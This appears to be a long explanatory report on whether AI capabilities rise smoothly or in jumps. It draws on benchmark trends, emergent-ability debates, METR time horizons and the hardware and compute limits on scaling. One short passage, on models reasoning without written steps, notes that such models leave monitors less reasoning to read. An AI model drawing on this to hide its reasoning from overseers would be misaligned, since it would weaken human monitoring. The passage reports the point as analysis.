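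That reply depends on the previous AI system being almost as good. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software found without such predecessors would be far better than whatever the world's computers were running, and could spread fast. Surplus hardware can therefore enlarge a jump that has some other cause, such as the discovery of a missing insight, but can't easily start one. This exception mattered more in 2018 than it does now, because developers already fill their chips with AI models and replace them with slightly better ones every few months.

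AI Impacts also considers payoff thresholds, where a small technical gain brings a large practical one. A slightly better boat, for example, might be the first that can reach the next island. In another of its examples, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers get per dollar would hardly change. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their explosive power was not clearly cheap.

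But this reasoning works only if people see the threshold coming and have time to invest. A few years before the first nuclear weapons, even physicists generally thought them impossible. The cost of explosive power may also be the wrong measure of what a government gained once a single aircraft could destroy a city.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind relies on the historical record in planning for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities should rise without large jumps as long as developers increase computation, data and research effort gradually. If this holds, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems at any time. It could also cope with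 an occasional jump in one narrow skill, because a model still weak at everything else would have trouble carrying out a complex plan.

Shah and colleagues do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort might multiply within months. Capabilities could then jump in a short time while still rising smoothly relative to the effort that produced them.

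They expect continuity mainly because thousands of researchers divide the work into many separate problems. If a hundred research projects contribute equally to progress and one suddenly delivers ten times its usual share, total progress rises by only 9%. If progress requires solving every problem, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Researchers also tend to make the easiest large gains first, which leaves fewer for later.

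Shah and colleagues use the AI Impacts investigation to check this reasoning against other fields. They note that an extensive search found only a few events worth more than a century of progress, and they accept Grace's conclusion that the base rate for AI is relatively low. But most of the 38 trends did not measure the main goal of anyone's research. The six that AI Impacts classes as measures of a product's performance are a better comparison. They contained two jumps of ten years or more and none of a century, which gives the assumption some support, though six trends is a small sample.

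The record also doesn't directly test the assumption, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years, while Shah and colleagues are concerned with jumps relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project raised spending on explosives research enormously, so nuclear weapons may be a smaller exception when measured relative to inputs than when measured in years. Finding out how often capabilities have jumped relative to inputs would require collecting spending and staffing figures for each trend.

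Shah and colleagues say that a large enough paradigm change could make the assumption false by replacing the current research problems with new ones, and they would then have to reconsider their whole approach. A new training method might also have its own scaling curve, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, and start well above existing systems. They consider this unlikely but don't rule it out. Users could also discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, giving people everywhere abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

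Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most persuasive argument against their view. For example, once a model can reason coherently for long enough, it might gain many new abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, improves results only in models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues reply that this is just the size at which the technique overtakes ordinary prompting, and that results with the technique improve smoothly as models grow. They also note that AI benchmarks have rarely shown large jumps across many tasks.

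### A technology that can do research

None of the technologies in the AI Impacts investigation could do research, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could speed up work on AI and on most other technologies. Anyone who thinks this difference is decisive can dismiss the 38 trends as the wrong comparison.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, grants that a trend line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height, and the essay argues that we don't understand intelligence well enough to say which height matters.

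Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear physics illustrates the same point. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that he was referring to a single nuclear pile, not to the jump in the power of weapons. A pile changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people gradually add material to it. If AI behaved like this, it would violate Google DeepMind's assumption even though nothing unusual had happened to computation, data or research effort.

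AI Impacts doubts that there is one such point for AI. People differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, so competition with humans should set in gradually. This is a good argument for work that people and machines can share, but a weaker one for work that a machine must do alone, because the machine may be fast and cheap for years before it is reliable enough to replace the person.

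The planes of 1919 were in that position, because they could not compete with ships until they had the range, and by then they were far ahead. Chain-of-thought prompting could compete with ordinary prompting from the start, so it took the lead as soon as it was slightly better. If AI can't compete for a job until it is reliable enough, who does that job could change suddenly even though AI's speed, cost and reliability had all improved smoothly. Forecasters would have some warning if they tracked reliability separately, just as an observer in 1915 could have followed the range of aircraft.

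## Whether AI capabilities have risen smoothly

Language models' average error in predicting text falls steadily as developers use more training compute, but their scores on a particular test may stay near zero for years and then climb most of the way to 100% within months. To find out whether AI capabilities have jumped, researchers have to distinguish sudden changes in the systems from sudden changes in the scores.

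### Predictable errors and unpredictable skills

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in training compute, number of parameters and amount of training text. Some of these relationships held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With the exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss that training can still remove. Developers use such scaling laws to plan expensive training runs. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

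Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of web text, and a model could learn it without a visible change in its loss.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many apparent cases of abilities appearing suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. If many abilities appear this way, a smooth trend in compute is little help in predicting what the next model can do.

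Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability when the metric counts only fully correct answers.

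More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead counted the wrong digits in each answer, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. Many of the jumps therefore come from the choice of metric, but they still matter when only a fully correct answer is useful, as with an accountant's total.

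Later studies found that the metric is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made performance start to rise at a smaller model size. From this they could sometimes predict when performance would rise in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so this gives about ten months of warning.

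### How a steady trend produces a sudden score

Researchers often describe the relationship between a model's ability and its score on a test with an S-curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)/w))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the ability at which a model gets half the questions right, and w is the width of the curve. The table shows how the score on one test changes if ability rises by 14 points a year, the recent rate on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and the width is 3 points.

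| Months after the score reaches 5% | Ability minus difficulty (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −22.8 | 0.05% |
| −6 | −15.8 | 0.5% |
| 0 | −8.8 | 5% |
| 3 | −5.3 | 14% |
| 6 | −1.8 | 35% |
| 9 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 12 | 5.2 | 85% |
| 15 | 8.7 | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount every month, but the score goes from 5% to 95% in about 15 months. It gains 28 percentage points between the sixth and ninth months of that period, compared with only five in the year before it reached 5%. At the start of that year, the score on a test with a few hundred questions would probably have been zero.

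How long the climb takes depends on the curve's width, which is only an assumption in this example. The curve is narrow if the questions are all about equally hard for models. A width of 1.5 points would shorten the climb to less than eight months, and a width of 6 would lengthen it to two and a half years.

People who design benchmarks usually make them slightly too hard for current models and lose interest once models master them, so the public mostly sees the steep middle of one S-curve after another. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* records a rise from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024 on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. A jump in ability could explain that rise, but the worked example would produce roughly the same rise without one.

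### Epoch's index and the arrival of reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, using a method that Ho and colleagues developed. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as overlapping tests link them. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) a score of 150. At the current rate, a year's progress is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

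In its first analysis of changes in the trend, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Epoch later separated reasoning models from other models. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning), to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

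To test whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This tests how well each curve forecasts, which is harder than fitting existing data. It also repeated the analysis with daily values so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

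On three of the measures, two separate straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher, so the best fit includes a jump, and it rose two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves fit almost as well on each measure, and the data are not enough to tell whether growth moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

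In Epoch's scoring, the best model before September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. Together, the two releases raised the top score by 12.7 points within six months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 2.1 years, so the discontinuity is about 1.6 years of progress.

This result depends on the earlier rate of progress. At Epoch's older figure of 8 points a year, the jump shrinks to 1.1 years of progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3 points a year, and at that rate the jump is 3.7 years. All of these estimates are far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years.

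The change in slope matters more. If the best models had kept improving by 6 points a year, they would have gained 12 points in the two years after September 2024, instead of about 28. This fits Grace's observation that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In Epoch's table of scores, the record among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. These early scores have wide error ranges, about 121 to 130 for GPT-4, so the flat year could partly be due to an error in GPT-4's score.

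GPT-4 may have been a larger jump than o1. It led the index for about a year, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes it as an outlier at launch. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would be about two years of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models, without subtracting the time between the two systems. But Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so it is hard to establish what the earlier trend was or whether GPT-4 broke it.

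The newest scores may show another small jump. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began its rollout on September 3, 2026, scored 166, close to the trend, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November 11, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which was higher than the pre-Astra trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A gain of eight points takes about seven months at the usual rate, but this one took about two, so the jump is equivalent to around five months of progress.

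Even that figure is doubtful, because Epoch re-estimates the scale as new results arrive and has changed its statistical method. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* put Astra's score at launch at 169, which would reduce the discontinuity to about two months.

A combined index can also hide jumps in particular fields. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, three points behind the earlier Claude Fable 5.1.

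### Puzzles and research mathematics

A modest gain in general ability can look dramatic on a single benchmark, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 17.6% and that GPT-5.2 Thinking, released four weeks later, scored 52.9%. The second model's ECI was only 3.7 points higher. If ARC-AGI-2 scores follow an S-curve with a width of 2.2 ECI points, that difference would account for the whole increase in score.

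But some of OpenAI's gain was specific to this kind of task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was almost level with GPT-5.2 on the index, got only 31.1% on the puzzles.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was much faster. This successor test places an AI system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and it must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

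On the curve in the worked example, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 15 months, but it took less than six. Much of the difference came from the first step. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 was 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6, the leader at launch, which is about half the gap the example would require. Either the curve for this test is unusually narrow, or models improved faster at these games than in general, perhaps because developers worked on such tasks once the test was public. Three readings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

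The result also depends on how the testers connect the model to the game. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, which treats all developers' models alike. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the model was identical in both runs. Keeping its reasoning added 37 percentage points, more than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra.

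Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a comment from OpenAI's announcement in which ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a meaningful step change. That is a fair description for ARC-AGI-3. But nobody can say how many years of progress the step represents, because the test had no trend before March.

Astra's gains elsewhere were more ordinary. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, compared with 65.7% for the model it replaced. SentiSense reported that Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, but a few days later Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two models equal scores on a revised version of the index.

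FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after it opened.

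This climb could have happened without a jump in capabilities. The best ECI score rose from 147.5 to 166 over roughly the same period, and an S-curve with a width of 2.8 points would turn that 18.5-point gain into the full climb.

Epoch also changed the test during those months. It found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and replaced Tier 4's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but barely changed the models' ranking. The earliest and latest scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and the true rise was probably somewhat smaller than the recorded one. With only 43 problems, each one is also worth more than two percentage points.

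### Tasks measured in human working time

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids the ceiling of 100% by measuring how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert, and lets an AI system try them all. It then fits another S-curve, which can be written as

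probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, k determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The estimated pace depends on which models METR includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again.

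Doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting points, as they would be if the trend were accelerating. But part of the difference came from a change in the tasks. When METR introduced a new set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This increased the ratio of GPT-5's estimate to those of the older models by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, although none of the models had changed. In March METR corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

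Epoch AI estimated from METR's data that progress had sped up by 40% in October 2024, much less than the fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 implies. METR's time horizon was also one of the three measures that accelerated in Epoch's later comparison of curves. The trend therefore probably steepened, but how much is uncertain.

Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a jump in February 2026 because METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 was about a month ahead of the trend if time horizons double every 89 days, and under five months ahead if they double every 196 days.

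Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty in the measurement is much larger than that. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would make it no better than GPT-5.2, while the high end would put it 1.7 years ahead at the slower of the two rates. The apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artifact.

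The interval is so wide because METR can locate the point where a model fails half the time only if its set includes some tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its limit. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have now reached that range, so the series can't be used to tell whether their abilities have jumped until METR adds longer tasks.

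METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. That would be another change of slope. But METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

### Reasoning without written steps

The best candidate for a recent jump comes from a test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Researchers measured time horizons under this restriction, using data up to April 2026. Their median forecast from these data was that the best models could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

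*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics. If 30 minutes is right, Astra reached a level in September 2026 that the researchers had expected around 2030, which makes it three to four years early. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require a chain of dependent steps, such as looking up one item to find out which item to look up next.

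This is a larger departure from trend than anything in the ECI since 2024, except on the slowest estimate of the earlier rate. The jump is still well short of ten years, and Astra solved so many of the tasks that the researchers could only give a broad range of 8 minutes to an hour. At eight minutes, the jump would be less than two years. It is also measured against a forecast, so it could reflect an error in the forecast rather than a break in the trend.

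The gain affected scores elsewhere much less, perhaps because models can normally write out their reasoning. It could matter more to people who monitor AI systems by reading that reasoning, since a model that can do longer tasks without writing it out gives them less to read.

### Abilities that benchmarks cover poorly

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's analysis focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these fields, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without clear right answers.

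Epoch's fourth measure, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasized in recent training. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

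Current systems look less capable when tested on everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's staff. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on November 17, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores on the ECI, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Nobody yet knows what ECI score corresponds to that standard, so a forecaster who extends the line at 14 points a year still can't say when a model will meet it.

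## How the cost and supply of hardware limit scaling

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, mostly because developers' budgets have grown, and budgets can't keep multiplying forever. Yet forecasters who extend the trend in AI capabilities assume that developers will keep adding resources as fast as they have in recent years.

### What fivefold growth is made of

The cost of a training run depends on how much hardware it occupies and for how long. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year. The value of the hardware in use at any moment must therefore have grown about 2.5-fold. Chips also delivered about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, which gives

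2.5 (more hardware) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (cheaper computation) ≈ 5

Measured in doublings, more hardware accounted for slightly less than 60% of the growth, and each of the other factors for about 20%. Epoch AI attributes a larger share to longer training runs, about a third of the growth since 2018. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth mainly to larger machines, the biggest of which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars.

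Cheaper computation has the longest record and will probably last longest, but it is far too slow to replace growing budgets.

By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year (1.5 for hardware × 2.5 for investment × 3 for algorithms). If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. It would still grow about three-million-fold in ten years, but growing investment would have produced about 10,000 times as much (2.5¹⁰). Reaching that higher level without growing investment would take about sixteen years instead of ten.

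Even then, existing capabilities would get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that requires $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Flat investment would mainly hold back new models that need more computation than anyone has used before. But this calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and they might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for their experiments.

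### When a longer run stops paying

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but it commits the developer to older algorithms and chips. If technology improves at a combined logarithmic rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). Its effective compute is then proportional to

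L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4. The best length is therefore about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. A run that takes longer would produce a better model if the developer waited and started later.

The limit on the length of training runs depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, runs stop being worthwhile in less than five months, whereas a twelve-month run is worthwhile if algorithms only double in efficiency each year. Epoch AI estimates that the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers expanded their clusters faster than before to compensate.

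### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run a developer could carry out by 2030. It examined four possible constraints: electricity, chips, training data and latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a large network of chips. It projected supply in 2030 from manufacturers' plans, utilities' forecasts and past growth. It assumed that a single developer could get 10% to 40% of the available chips or data-center power, and that a run would last two to nine months.

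Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and drew values from the ranges at random to see how the results varied. It linked some of the quantities because if the world invests heavily in chips, it will probably invest in power stations too. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. A token is a word or part of a word.

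| Constraint | Supply or limit in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds or more per layer for each batch of data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

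Together, the constraints would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000, also reaching about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could continue until 2030, with electricity likely to run short first and chips second. It didn't try to predict whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

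A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 20 million of them working at 40% of that speed would finish in about five months. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's production, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. In 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s.

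The data limit follows from Chinchilla scaling, which calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so a run on D tokens uses 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3D², FLOP. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would need more than 800 trillion tokens.

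Epoch AI thought that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the supply of training data, although nobody knows how much models learn about reasoning from video. Developers could also train on text written by other models. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating good enough text would take about as much computation as training on it, which would double the total computation needed. Because of these uncertainties, the range for data is the widest of the four.

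Latency limits the size of a training run because a model must finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next. Thousands of chips can work on a batch in parallel, but the data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. At 120 microseconds per layer, a model with 850 layers needs a tenth of a second for each batch, however many chips the developer adds. A nine-month run therefore has time for about 240 million batches. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, as outside observers have guessed for GPT-4, the model trains on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is hundreds of times larger than the run projected for 2030, and developers could raise the limit with larger batches or better connections between chips.

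The largest training run since then that outsiders have been able to estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as the biggest runs of 2024 and ahead of the fourfold trend. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, or about threefold a year. Developers have published little about the size of their more recent runs, so outsiders can't tell whether they have kept to that pace.

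### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model and deliver it to the logic quickly. Manufacturers make these parts separately, then mount them side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any part limits the number of finished chips.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were in shorter supply than logic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic. AI companies could buy several times as much logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. They have few other customers to outbid for packaging and memory, so suppliers have to build new capacity before AI companies can buy much more.

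Packaging capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when it projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, so its capacity more than doubled each year on average.

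Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Memory makers achieved some of their early growth by converting production lines that had made ordinary computer memory, which they can do only once per line.

Language models use memory heavily because a chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token it writes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 0.9 milliseconds even if the arithmetic takes no time. Serving hundreds of users at once lets them share each read of the parameters, but the chips must then also hold and read every user's earlier text. Faster logic therefore helps little with this work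 unless memory improves too.

### How fast the world is adding chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Their capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that by mid-2026 it had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI investment by all companies was approaching a trillion dollars a year. That is almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

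In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, loans or new investors, unless their operating cash grew as fast as their spending.

If spending grows 70% a year and price-performance improves 49% a year, the computing power bought grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown at about that rate since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

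Some suppliers are growing much faster. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. About 65 percentage points of that increase came from shipping more chips, and the rest came from more powerful chips.

If spending on chips stopped rising, scaling would slow over several years instead of stopping at once, because the total stock of chips would keep growing for some time. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of it. If companies then spent the same amount each year on chips that improved by 49% a year, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth would then settle towards the rate at which chips improve.

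### How long developers can outgrow the world's supply

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the total supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a fourfold increase each year. Even then, it had only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other AI software.

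That share can't rise above 100%. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the more recent sales figures suggest, they would need all of it in about three and a half years.

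A single training run has more room to grow than a company does. Chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, the size of the training run Epoch AI projected for 2030. Training Grok 4 took about 0.25% of that. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year. A developer that owned a tenth of the world's chips and used them all for one six-month run could raise the share to 5%. At current growth rates, the largest run would reach 5% in a little over four years.

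Developers can delay the limit by moving chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years, even if developers' total computing power grew more slowly. The gain comes only once, because a company that already uses most of its chips for training has few left to move.

Once the leading developers have most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the chip industry allows. If chips improve by 49% a year, developers would have to increase their investment about 2.7-fold each year to keep quadrupling their computing power. Annual investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $20 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy first.

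### Customers and training runs compete for chips

Developers need chips both to train new models and to run finished ones. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a cofounder of Epoch AI, points out that a bigger model takes more computing power every time someone uses it, as well as during training. He thinks people overlooked this for years.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of this capacity with demand for it. It estimates how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is about 20 billion for requests that contain 8,000 tokens, but 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when AI agents work on long programming tasks. In both cases, capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

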